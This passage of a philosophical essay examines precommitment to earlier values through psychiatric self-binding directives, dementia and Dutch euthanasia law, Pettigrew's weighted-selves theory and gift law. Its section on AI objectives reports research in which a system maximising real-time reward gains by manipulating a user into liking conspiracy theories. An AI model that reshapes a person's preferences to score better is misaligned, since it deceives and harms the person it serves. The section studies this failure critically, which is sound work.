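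These safeguards are sensible, but authorising the treatment can take more than four weeks, according to Scholten and colleagues. A delay that long defeats much of the directive's purpose for a woman who wanted her doctors to act in the first week. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), reports that very few Dutch patients complete a directive and that clinicians rarely use the ones that exist.

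Dutch patients can also refuse treatment in advance, under a 1995 Act that covers both physical and mental illness. But *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that doctors can override a psychiatric patient's advance refusal if her condition puts her or others at risk of serious harm and she meets the other criteria for compulsory care. So a request for treatment that she made while well can prevail over her later objection, but a refusal she made while well may be overridden. The original-values rule would treat the request and the refusal alike, but Dutch psychiatric law doesn't, because it is partly meant to prevent harm.

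In Germany, advance directives are legally binding, but doctors who want to treat a patient against her present wishes must still meet the ordinary criteria for involuntary treatment. She can't replace those criteria with her own. England and Wales have no provision for self-binding directives, but researchers there have suggested that a patient could use an ordinary advance directive to request an assessment when particular symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that she needed to be in hospital, and they could take her directive into account.

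### What patients think

Gergel and colleagues published the first large study of what patients think of self-binding directives in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. Patients and carers completed 1,131 questionnaires, a response rate of 5.61 per cent. The researchers could use the answers of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

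The researchers asked respondents whether a "self-binding statement" was a good idea. Such a statement would mean that the person wanted their care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 respondents, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 120 (13 per cent) were neutral, and 90 (10 per cent) said no. The researchers then asked why and analysed the 565 replies that were clear. Supporters gave 82 per cent of these replies, but the 77 per cent figure is the better guide to opinion, because 64 per cent of supporters gave a usable reason, compared with only 31 per cent of the neutral group.

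Among the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell," wrote one, who was often extraordinarily grateful after an episode not to have died by suicide. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits (58) or ideas such as empowerment (36). Some described themselves as a different person when ill, which resembles Parfit's language, but they were disowning wishes that they expected to lose again within weeks or months.

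Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking during an episode was valid. One enjoyed being manic and reported being "happy, productive", and able to move life on in important ways. This person thought their depressions did far more damage, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment of both. A directive that covered only depression might suit them. Of the respondents quoted, this one is most like the older Russian, because they object to the idea that their other state is a mistake.

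These results have several weaknesses. The respondents were mostly white, female and well educated, and people who distrust psychiatry may have been less likely to reply. Presumably most people filled in the questionnaire while fairly well, which is Schelling's worry about who gets to write on these subjects. The question also didn't mention force, so someone could want their care plan respected without having pictured being physically restrained. However, 352 of the 565 respondents had been in hospital for their mental health and 193 had experienced detention, so many of them knew what involuntary treatment involves. Detention was also more common among supporters (36 per cent) than opponents (25 per cent).

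Later studies had similar findings. Scholten and colleagues compared research carried out with patients, relatives and professionals in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2021. Most participants viewed self-binding directives favorably. Their worries were largely practical, such as vague wording, a shortage of beds, or staff being unable to find the document in a crisis. Some also worried that relatives or doctors might pressure someone into signing. Few or none objected that the person who signs and the person in crisis are not the same, although this objection is prominent in the philosophical literature. People who have been through several episodes can answer it from experience, because they returned to their usual selves each time.

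Scholten and colleagues also cite evidence that psychiatric advance directives significantly reduce involuntary admissions. That evidence covers such directives in general, so it doesn't show what the self-binding clause adds. Involuntary admissions are also an odd measure of whether the clause works. If a woman has asked her doctors to admit her against her will and they do, her plan has worked, but her admission counts as a failure by this measure.

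The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning, but it rejects assessments of mental capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. These positions are hard to reconcile. If nobody may judge that illness has impaired a patient's thinking, then whenever she contradicts her own plan, her doctors have two equally authoritative instructions. They can't use the reason most of the survey's respondents gave for preferring the earlier one.

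### Margo

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, got to know a woman with dementia called Margo, whom he described as severely incapacitated but also "one of the happiest people I have known". The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin retold her story in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and asked readers to imagine that, before her illness, Margo had signed a directive refusing anything beyond palliative care if she developed dementia. In *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018), her reason is that such a life would lack things she considers essential to a worthwhile one, including self-awareness. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

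Dworkin thinks the doctors should withhold the antibiotics. He relies on a distinction that The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025) summarises. *Experiential interests* are interests in how things feel, such as enjoying music or a warm bath. *Critical interests* are interests in what a person believes makes their life better, such as having been a good parent, whether or not they feel anything as a result. Dworkin gives critical interests more weight, and argues that someone with dementia can't form new ones but keeps those she formed earlier. So Margo's contentment counts for something, but her earlier conviction about how her life should go counts for more.

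An easier case suggests how Margo could still have an interest in something she has forgotten. If a man has spent forty years building up a village library and it burns down while he is in a coma, many people would say that something bad has happened to him, although he will never know. But saving the library would not take away anything he enjoys, whereas following Margo's directive would take away all her remaining pleasures. The argument therefore depends on Dworkin's claim that critical interests outweigh experiential ones even in her case.

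Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, asks whether the patient is the same person who wrote the directive, whether she could have foreseen what living with dementia would be like, and whether her former self has authority over her life and death. Dworkin's position requires at least that the former self has this authority, and critics have challenged him on all three points.

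The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that people can't know before the illness how their values and enjoyment of life will change, so their directive isn't a well-informed expression of what they want once they have dementia. The philosopher Anna Mahtani, in an LSE interview on this question, adds that the earlier self doesn't know what having dementia is like, and the later self may have lost information that the earlier one had. She recommends telling people much more, before they sign, about life with dementia and the support available.

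Dresser's objection is strong when someone signs a directive because she expects to be miserable, since she might never have signed if she had known she would be as happy as Margo. But Margo's reason was that she would lose her self-awareness, and she was right about that. She could have read Firlik's account of her future and signed anyway. Dresser's remaining objection is that the directive expresses the priorities of a woman who prized self-awareness, while the doctors are treating a woman who doesn't miss it.

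The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues, against Dworkin, that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them. Wanting a biscuit is different from thinking it would be wrong to let a friend sit alone at lunch. A woman who makes a point of keeping her friend company every day has a view about how to live, even if by evening she can't remember having done it. On Jaworska's account, such a patient's interests go beyond the pleasures of the moment, so Dworkin can't set aside her present wishes on the grounds that she has only experiential interests. Whether this argument applies to Margo depends on how much of this ability she still has, and her happiness doesn't show that she has it.

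Her argument also implies that some apparent losses are changes in values. If a retired judge who always despised sentimentality comes to care more than anything about her doll, one can say that her values have changed, or that the illness has destroyed the person she was and left the affection. In *Still There*, Carter proposes that decision-makers compare the values behind a directive with those the person expresses now. If the person is plainly contented, decision-makers may need to overrule the directive because she has dropped the values it rests on. Carter admits that most Western societies lack the institutions to make such comparisons. Somebody would also have to decide whether a patient has dropped a value or only lost the ability to explain it.

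### Whether the patient is the same self

Parfit's argument about successive selves would give Margo's doctors a simpler reason to ignore her directive if dementia has made her a different person from the one who wrote it. Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, accepts that dementia might produce a different individual but argues that the directive can still bind, because the earlier individual once occupied the same body and people have rights over what happens to their bodies after they are gone.

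Most people accept a similar right over burial and organ donation. But Margo, unlike a corpse, can still enjoy things, so her earlier self's right would have to be much stronger than the one behind a funeral plan. The argument also supports the Russian's commitment less than one might expect, because he hadn't yet inherited the land when he made the commitment, whereas the young Margo already had the body she made rules about.

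The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil instead describes the patient as the same self, disintegrating. If that is right, a woman who writes a directive at sixty about the end of her illness is planning for her own life, not somebody else's, and she has the usual reasons to care about what happens to her. The description also explains why Margo's present wishes don't cancel her directive as a change of mind would. To change her mind, she would have to weigh her old reasons and reject them, and she can no longer do that.

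Even so, her being the same self doesn't show that her doctors should let her die. If the earlier Margo had a right to plan for the later patient because they are the same person, the later patient has a claim on her doctors' care for the same reason. Someone with advanced dementia can still be frightened or in pain, and can still enjoy the day. But she can't do the work that, for Korsgaard, makes a person one agent, so the people around her have to do some of it for her, and they won't always agree on which part of her to speak for.

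### The Dutch euthanasia ruling

A directive like Margo's tells doctors what not to do, but Dutch law also lets people ask in advance for a doctor to end their life. Euthanasia remains a crime in the Netherlands, but since 2002 a doctor who meets a list of conditions and reports the death escapes prosecution. The request must be voluntary and well considered, and the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If a patient can no longer express her will, an earlier written request can replace a spoken one. The conditions then apply *mutatis mutandis*, with the necessary changes, which the legislators left others to work out.

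*Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes the case that tested this. The patient, a 74-year-old woman, was determined not to spend years in a nursing home with dementia, as her mother had. Shortly after her own diagnosis, she signed a directive requesting euthanasia when she was "still somewhat competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she revised the clause to request euthanasia "when I consider the time right for such", ending with a reference to euthanasia "at my request".

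By the time she entered the home she could no longer decide about euthanasia, and her husband asked the doctor there to act on the directive. On several occasions, when the doctor asked whether she wanted to die, the patient said something like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet!" One physician found her cheerful, though the record also describes her as suffering because she missed her husband. In April 2016 the doctor secretly put a sedative in her coffee. During the lethal injection the patient woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the doctor finished.

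The regional committee that reviews euthanasia cases decided that the doctor had broken the rules, because the two versions of the directive contradicted each other and she should have erred on the side of caution. It also thought she should have stopped when the patient moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and a higher board reduced this to a warning. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case under the Act, although they asked the court not to punish her. The District Court in The Hague ruled that she had acted with due care. It reasoned that the directive would have been pointless if the clause meant that only the patient could choose the moment.

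The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that ruling and explained when a doctor may act on such a request. The document must specifically ask for euthanasia if advanced dementia leaves the patient unable to express her will. The doctor may look beyond its literal wording to other evidence of what she intended. The patient must be suffering unbearably, which dementia can cause without any other illness. The doctor has reason to consult two independent physicians and may sedate the patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably. But the doctor can't go ahead if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind when she wrote the request.

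The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) reports that the court also set aside the disciplinary warning in a parallel judgment on the same day. Both appeals served only to clarify the law, so neither changed the outcome for the doctor.

The judges didn't adopt the original-values rule. A patient's past request makes euthanasia permissible only if she is also suffering unbearably now, so no Dutch doctor could end Margo's life just because she had signed a request. Even when a request meets every condition, the doctor may refuse it, so it doesn't create a duty like the one the Russian's wife took on.

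Buijsen thinks both judgments are badly flawed. He complains that the court relied on parliamentary documents from about twenty years earlier and never mentioned fundamental rights, including the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. He also points out that, read literally, the phrase "no longer capable of expressing her will" covers only a patient in a deep coma. The doctor in this case took the opposite view and said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said she didn't want to die.

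The patient's "not now" could have come from a woman who still wanted euthanasia later or from one who had come to like being alive. The doctor could have told her what was about to happen and watched how she reacted, and the first disciplinary board criticised the doctor for not trying. By allowing sedation beforehand, the court let doctors suppress behaviour that might count against them. This is tolerable only if they have already looked hard for signs of objection.

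A person's compliance with an earlier instruction can also be misleading. In the film *Still Alice*, which Vulliermet and Kenis (2024) discuss, a professor with Alzheimer's disease records a video telling her future self to take sleeping pills. If her future self obeyed because the woman in the video sounded kind, that would not be a considered decision to die.

### After the ruling

Dutch doctors reported 162 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2019. NL Times' *Euthanasia for patients with dementia nearly triples since 2020* gives 170 for 2020 and 499 for 2025. The ruling seems to explain little of this rise, because very few of these patients relied on a directive. Buijsen counts 14 out of 947 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.5 per cent. For 2025, Skipr's *Aantal meldingen van euthanasie gestegen tot boven de 10.000* gives seven such patients, while Swissinfo's *La eutanasia supera por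 primera vez el 6% del total de muertes* gives eleven case files. That is 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of the year's dementia cases, so the proportion has hardly changed.

The annual report of the Dutch euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) does not explain the rise in dementia cases. It also does not count the requests that doctors refused, which may outnumber those they granted, so its figures do not show how often doctors decline after reading a directive and seeing the patient.

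For the earlier period, BioEdge's *Researchers cast spotlight on Dutch euthanasia for dementia* (2025) describes a review of 75 published cases. Doctors relied on a directive in 16 of them. Buijsen counts 14 for nearly the same years, so classifying the cases takes some judgement. The reviewers thought doctors often "read in" what they supposed an incapacitated patient would say.

Almost all other people with dementia who choose euthanasia have it while they are still competent. Jaap Breugem, who had Alzheimer's disease and died by euthanasia in November 2025, said beforehand, "I want to die as myself, not as a shadow of myself." People who make this choice may give up months or years that they would have enjoyed. Legislators could let them wait by making directives more dependable, but that would also make it more likely that a doctor ends the life of someone who has stopped wanting to die.

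### The patients and the nobleman

In both settings, a competent patient can rewrite her directive. The woman with bipolar disorder can revoke hers whenever she is well, and none of the Dutch rulings depended on whether the patient had the right to amend hers in 2015. Doctors therefore follow the latest values the patient held while she could still decide. The Russian at fifty can still decide, so by this standard his wife should let him release her from her promise. Medical practice supports holding someone to an earlier choice only when illness has impaired their judgement, and Parfit excluded that possibility from his story.

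Dworkin's argument doesn't help the young Russian either, although the change in his values lasts, as it does in dementia. Dworkin can put Margo's old convictions first because he thinks she has formed no new ones. The older Russian has new convictions about property, family and what makes a good life, so he has critical interests of his own. Jaworska's point about patients who can still value things fully applies to him. His mind is still orderly, though his opinions have changed.

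The stakes also differ. If Margo's doctors follow her directive, she dies, while the Russian whose wife refuses him only ends up less rich than he hoped. This is a reason to demand less certainty before holding him to the gift than before holding her to the directive. The gift would also help other people, whereas Margo signed for her own sake. If a doctor may end a life only when the old request and the present suffering both support it, the wife might likewise look for a present reason, such as the peasants' poverty, in addition to her husband's old wish.

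The Russian's wife could borrow the detailed requirements of psychiatric directives. Her husband asked for a promise with no conditions and no end date, and nobody checked whether he understood what he was giving up. A Dutch patient who wants staff to hold her for six weeks must satisfy an independent physician that she is able to make that decision. She must also describe the circumstances in which they should hold her and state when they must stop. The Russian could have had an outsider question him before he signed, and he could have written exceptions and an end date into the promise.

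Patients and professionals worry about directives going out of date, and the usual remedy is to review them regularly. The Russian couldn't have adopted this remedy, though, because if he had to confirm his instructions every five years, the man he was afraid of becoming could let them lapse.

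## Counting earlier and current values together

Both rules make the wife act on one man's values and set the other's aside. She could instead count both, so that the older man's wishes matter a great deal without cancelling the young man's. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) gives the fullest account of how to do this. He came to the problem after struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change his values.

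### A weighted average

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are that person's selves at different times. Only one self can act at a time, and it decides for the whole group until the next takes over. He argues that the group should combine its members' values by taking a weighted average.

In standard decision theory, you give each possible outcome a number, its *utility*, for how much you value it. You multiply each utility by how likely the outcome is, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Pettigrew keeps all of this but replaces your present utilities with an average over your selves:

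V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) × (αₛ₁Uₛ₁ + αₛ₂Uₛ₂ + … + αₛₙUₛₙ)

*a* is an option and *s* is one way the world might turn out. Uₛ₁ is the utility your first self gives to what happens in *s* if you choose *a*, and αₛ₁ is that self's weight. You multiply each self's utility by its weight, with the weights summing to one, and add the results for all *n* selves. You then multiply this total by Pₐ(s), the probability you now give to *s* if you choose *a*, and add up the products over all the ways the world might turn out.

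The probabilities come only from your present self. Burri (2022) explains in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that sound present beliefs already take account of earlier ones. So if the young Russian didn't know about the debts on the estates, the average still includes his concern for the peasants but not his ignorance.

Suppose the young man values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older man values giving at 2 and keeping at 7. If the young man's weight is *w*, the older man's is 1 − *w*. Giving then scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*), and keeping scores 7(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is one third, and giving wins at any higher weight. The young man needs only half as much weight as the older man to reach a tie because he cares twice as much about the outcome. The gap between his two options is 10, and the older man's is 5.

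### Whether the past counts at all

The American philosopher Richard Brandt would have given the young man's values no weight. He thought it strange for someone deciding what to do for himself to go partly by what he wanted ten years ago. On this view the man of fifty should keep the land, no matter how strongly he once wanted to give it away. But Brandt was writing about what people do for themselves, and the Russian's decision also affects the peasants.

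Much of the appeal of Brandt's view comes from cases in which people have outgrown an ambition. When Parfit was young, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The English philosopher Richard Hare wanted to drive trains as a small boy, and he imagined being offered the job just as he was about to start a doctorate in Greek literature. Few people would tell him to take the job because he had once wanted it.

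The young Russian's wish has the same form as Parfit's, since he wanted the peasants to have the land whatever he might want later. If Parfit's old wish has no force, that form alone can't give the Russian's wish force.

But the two wishes differ in another way. Someone who has stopped caring can often still fulfil an old wish about the world, but seldom an old wish about how to live. *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* argues that fulfilling a desire you no longer hold can still make your past life go better. Even if that is right, Parfit's younger self wanted to live as a poet, and a philosopher who wrote poems grudgingly wouldn't be living that life. The young Russian wanted the peasants to own the land, and they would own it just as fully if his older self handed it over reluctantly.

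Brandt attributes a harder case to Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin. In Pettigrew's version, Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If past values count for nothing, he should send for one, since he has only minutes left and won't change back. Brandt replied that Bill's new wish isn't "ideal" and that we should ignore it. Pettigrew points out that this leaves Bill with nothing to guide him, because Brandt had already ruled out Bill's old values.

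Pettigrew doesn't think the case refutes Brandt either, because he doubts that Bill's values have changed. He thinks Bill still cares more about integrity than about comfort, but terror is stopping him from acting on those values. In the same way, an anxious traveller may take a long route by land without really believing that the plane is likely to crash. On this view, Bill is much like the smoker with a craving, and his *present* values already count against calling the priest.

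For contrast, Pettigrew imagines Brenda, an atheist who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a weekend in Rome, returns to it every day, and converts. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she asks for a priest. Most of us would be much more willing to say that she may have one.

Someone at Bill's bedside may find it hard to tell whether he is tempted or is more like Brenda. If he is visibly torn, that suggests temptation, but a man who calmly asked for a priest every day for a week would look more like Brenda, even if fear had started him thinking. The Russian at fifty resembles Brenda, because he isn't torn and has had years to reflect. Bill's case therefore gives no reason to side with the young man.

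### Debts to earlier selves

Pettigrew's own argument against Brandt begins with Roshni and her grandmother. The grandmother, who has since died, worked long hours in manual jobs to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later put aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but decides to go because her grandmother wanted her to. Pettigrew thinks we would find this a sound reason. Accepting it requires only the assumptions that Roshni may want to do good to someone who made sacrifices for her, and that we can benefit the dead by bringing about things they valued throughout their lives.

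In Pettigrew's next example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and stayed in to practise and study when her friends went out. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she most wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place that she wouldn't have won without that work. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to the earlier selves who did the work.

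One difference is that Roshni's grandmother died still holding her values, while Blandine gave hers up. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's earlier selves never gave anything up. They ceased to exist still holding their values, and a different self replaced them. This answer won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think of a person as a group of selves. For Korsgaard, Blandine has revised her own plan, and there is no separate benefactor to whom she owes anything.

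Pettigrew then argues that such debts can be obligatory. Under his *Beneficiary Principle*, a self that has justly benefited from a past self's sacrifices must give some weight to that past self's preferences. The principle resembles one John Rawls used to explain why people who enjoy public services should pay taxes. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that it may be wrong to *force* you to repay an unrequested benefit even though you owe something for it. In his version, a greater sacrifice strengthens the obligation and increases the weight due to the past self's preferences. If the beneficiary could not refuse the benefit, the obligation is weaker, but the weight stays the same.

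The principle seems to allow moral blackmail, since people could do you favours to put you in their debt. To prevent this, Pettigrew counts an act as a sacrifice only if the person doesn't expect compensation and wouldn't receive any even if everything went as they intended. So if Roshni's grandmother taught her in order to get her to university, the teaching was an investment, not a sacrifice, and the principle gives the grandmother's wishes no weight. It applies only if she taught Roshni so that Roshni could choose for herself.

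This excludes the blackmailers, but it also excludes most of the people the principle seemed designed for. If the younger Blandine practised to become a musician, her investment failed, and her present self owes her nothing. If she studied to give her later self a free choice, she has a claim, but little to complain about when that self chooses physics.

The young Russian has a weak claim under the principle. His older self inherited the estates, and the young man mainly tried to stop him from keeping them. Suppose, though, that the young man had lived very cheaply for ten years to pay off the debts on the land. The older man would have benefited, but the young man would have done it so that the peasants could have the land free of debt, which makes it an investment by Pettigrew's definition. It is odd that he would lose his claim because he had a definite purpose.

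A related principle helps the peasants more. Pettigrew suggests that people who have benefited from harm to others should give some weight to the preferences of those who were harmed, and he uses this to explain why reparations for slavery might be due. If the Russian's family grew rich on the forced labour of serfs, the older man must give some weight to the serfs' wishes, even if he was never a socialist.

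### Dividing the land

Suppose now that the wife can consent to revoke the gift of any part of the land. To keep the sums simple, let each man care only about the portion that goes to his own cause, and let his utility be the square root of that portion. The first acres then matter most to him, and a quarter of the land is worth half as much to him as all of it. If the peasants get a fraction *x*, the weighted total is

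*w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(1 − *x*)

If the young man's weight is one third, this is highest at *x* = one fifth. The peasants then get 20 per cent of the land, which is less than the weight given to the young man, who wanted them to have it.

This is because the weights multiply utility, not acres. If the peasants have a third of the land and the husband has two thirds, a small extra strip for the peasants adds about 0.87 times its size to the young man's utility, which his weight reduces to 0.29. The same strip given to the husband adds only 0.61 times its size to the older man's utility, because he already has more land, but his greater weight makes this 0.41. So the total rises as land moves from the peasants to the husband, until he has 80 per cent and a further strip would add the same on either side. With square-root utility, the two portions are always in the ratio of the squares of the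 weights, here 1 to 4.

The table compares this with the earlier choice between giving everything and keeping everything.

| Young man's weight | Score for giving everything | Score for keeping everything | Peasants' portion if the land is divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6% |
| One third | 4.7 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 84% |

In the last column, each man values having all the land for his cause equally, so the young man no longer gains from having the stronger preference. The result also depends heavily on taking utility to be the square root of the portion. If utility were the logarithm of the portion, the land would follow the weights exactly and the peasants would get a third. If every acre mattered as much as the one before, the man with the greater weight would get everything. So anyone who thinks a third of the weight should mean a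 third of the land is assuming something about how much each man cares about successive acres.

### Comparing the two men's utilities

These calculations assume that both men's utilities are on the same scale, so that 7 for the older man means as much as 7 for the young one. The older man's choices can show how his preferences compare with each other, but not with anyone else's. Adding 5 to his figures for both giving and keeping would change nothing, because only the gap between them matters, but doubling both would raise the weight that the young man needs from a third to a half. If the land is divisible and the young man has a weight of one third, doubling the older man's utilities would cut the peasants' portion from 20 to about 6 per cent, while doubling the young man's would raise it to half.

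One convention, the zero-one rule, sets each man's worst option at 0 and his best at 1. The young man then needs a weight of one half, however strongly he feels. The rule is simple, but it treats a mild preference for keeping the land as equal to a strong wish to give it away.

*Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* calls comparing one person's preferences at different times a notorious challenge, and sets it aside to ask how much it matters how long someone holds a preference. The answer could make a large difference in the Russian's case. Suppose he was a socialist from twenty to thirty-five and a conservative from then until he died at eighty. If weight follows years, his younger self gets 15 of the 60 years, or a quarter of the weight, and his older self should keep the land. If he had died at fifty, his younger self would have got half, and the peasants should have had the land. But his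 wife has to decide while he is alive, and it seems wrong for the peasants' prospects to worsen with each year he stays healthy.

### Who sets the weights

Even with an agreed scale, someone has to choose the weights, and Pettigrew finds few rules for doing so. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the Open for Debate blog, he says that you owe some weight to your future selves because your decisions affect them, but that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". In the book he suggests giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected, in Parfit's sense, to your present self.

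If the Russian follows this advice at both ages, he reverses his decision. At twenty-five he might give his young self a weight of 0.7. Giving then scores 7.6 and keeping scores 2.1, so he signs. At fifty he might give that young self a weight of only 0.2. Keeping then scores 5.6 and giving scores 3.6, so he asks his wife to revoke the gift. He has averaged correctly both times, but she still faces the same conflict.

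Economists since Strotz have objected that people who reverse themselves like this are open to exploitation. A lawyer could charge the Russian to draw up the document and charge him again to undo it, leaving him where he started but poorer. Pettigrew accepts that people who weight their selves in this way are often exploitable, but denies that this makes them irrational. The Russian's earlier and later selves would agree if they used the same weights, for instance by counting every self equally. But Pettigrew thinks rationality can't require equal weights, because people would then sometimes feel alienated from their own decisions.

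Burri argues that this freedom limits the theory's practical use, and discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that after he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's advice about connectedness favours signing. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity later. On the same advice, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to the better values, which would mean giving the money to charity in both cases.

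This would also favour the peasants, both in Parfit's story and in the reversed one about the young reactionary. But the wife would then be judging which man is right about the land, and which values came first would no longer matter much. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers which attitudes belong in the sum. In his example, you are deciding whether to marry, and you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. He concludes that how you would feel about a life if you didn't lead it is irrelevant to what you prudently ought to do. So the longing for marriage that you would feel as a single person is no reason to marry.

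Pettigrew's formula mostly respects this, because the future selves who judge an outcome are those who would exist if it came about. In the Russian's case, the older man's 2 for giving is the value he puts on losing his land while he still owns it. If he gave the land away, settled into a smaller house and came to value the gift at 8, the 8 would belong in the sum. Giving would then beat keeping by 8 to 7 even if the young man had no weight. But neither he nor his wife can be sure that his view would change this way, and he might just as easily grow bitter.

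### Objectives for an AI system

Designers of AI systems that serve people for years have to build in a choice between a person's earlier and later values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order her some. The paper models such cases with a *reward function*, which scores the system's actions according to what the person wants. This function can change over time, and the system's own actions can change it.

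They compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Values that score each outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | The person's earlier objections to influence don't count |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | It can lock in old values |
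| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of the moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, with no looking ahead | The system is less capable and can still influence people |
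| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, each with a veto | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

Initial reward is close to the original-values rule. Carroll and colleagues show what can go wrong with it by adapting Parfit's lost ambition example. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, so the system pushes him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the system keeps him at it because it counts only his initial wish.

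Real-time reward is closer to the current-values rule, and it fails in the opposite direction. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it makes him like them, and each one after that scores 100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, its highest-scoring policy is to make him like them.

Of the eight objectives, natural shifts is the closest to Pettigrew's average because it also combines several sets of values by weight. Each set's weight is the probability that the person would have held it at that time if the system had done nothing. If an AI steward had talked the Russian out of socialism, its work would still be evaluated by the socialist values he would otherwise have kept. If comfort would have made him conservative anyway, his conservative values would be used instead. Unlike Pettigrew's average, this objective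 gives his youthful ideals no weight once they would have faded without the system's influence.

Later work has mostly warned against holding people to their old preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies Pettigrew's idea to assistants that learn only from a user's history, and so give all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. In its model, stronger anchoring to old preferences made the population worse off, though faster updating could offset some of the harm. This population-level result doesn't settle what an assistant should do for Alice, who asked it to hold her to an old preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes of moral preference, which a system should follow, from changes it might ignore. For example, a later preference deserves more trust if people formed it by thinking the cases through, and less if they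 had stopped considering all the information.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the only one of the eight that guarantees that no version of the person ends up worse off, by that version's own values, than if the system had done nothing. What it recommends for the Russian depends on what counts as doing nothing. If he has signed the document, the gift goes through unless somebody acts. Revoking it would take the young man from 10 to 0, so the steward may not revoke it. If he hasn't signed anything, he keeps the land unless somebody acts. Giving it away would take the older man from 7 to 2, so the steward may not do that either. Dividing the land doesn't help, because any division leaves one of the two men worse off than doing nothing would. Whoever sets the default therefore decides what happens to the land, and in Parfit's story the young man set it by signing.

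## How the law limits control of property by past decisions

The young man could set that default only if his signature had legal effect. In many legal systems it would have had none, because he didn't yet own the land he was giving away.

### Gifts and promises to give

A completed gift transfers property at once. If a landowner gives a farm to a villager, it is hers even if he later changes his mind about landowning. A promise to give transfers nothing until the giver acts again. The young Russian attempts something in between, a transfer that takes effect but that he can still reverse if his wife agrees.

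According to Petroff Law Firm's *Article 953 of the French Civil Code*, a person in France can take back a lifetime gift only if the recipient broke its conditions, the recipient was ungrateful, or the giver has since had a child. A giver therefore can't take a gift back just because he has lost the ideals behind it. Ingratitude here means something serious, such as an attempt on the giver's life or a refusal to feed him when he is destitute.

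A court upholding a completed gift doesn't ask what the giver valued at the time, so it isn't applying the original-values rule, though it may appear to be. It would uphold even a gift made out of vanity, because the property has a new owner whose rights don't depend on the giver's reasons.

Until the gift is complete, the giver is much freer to change their mind. In 1893 an Englishwoman signed a deed giving trustees whatever she would inherit from her brother and sister. She handed over the inheritance when her sister died, but by the time her brother died she had changed her mind. The judge in *In re Ellenborough, Towry Law v Burne* (1903) let her keep her brother's property. When she signed, she could only hope to inherit, because her brother and sister were alive and could still change their wills. The trustees had also paid nothing. The judge said they could have enforced the deed if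 they had paid, because "an assignment for value binds the conscience of the assignor."

The Russian is in nearly the same position. If he too had only a hope of inheriting, an English court following this decision would let him keep the estates without his wife's consent, because there would be no completed gift to revoke. The peasants would have a stronger claim if they had given him something substantial in return, such as several years of extra labour.

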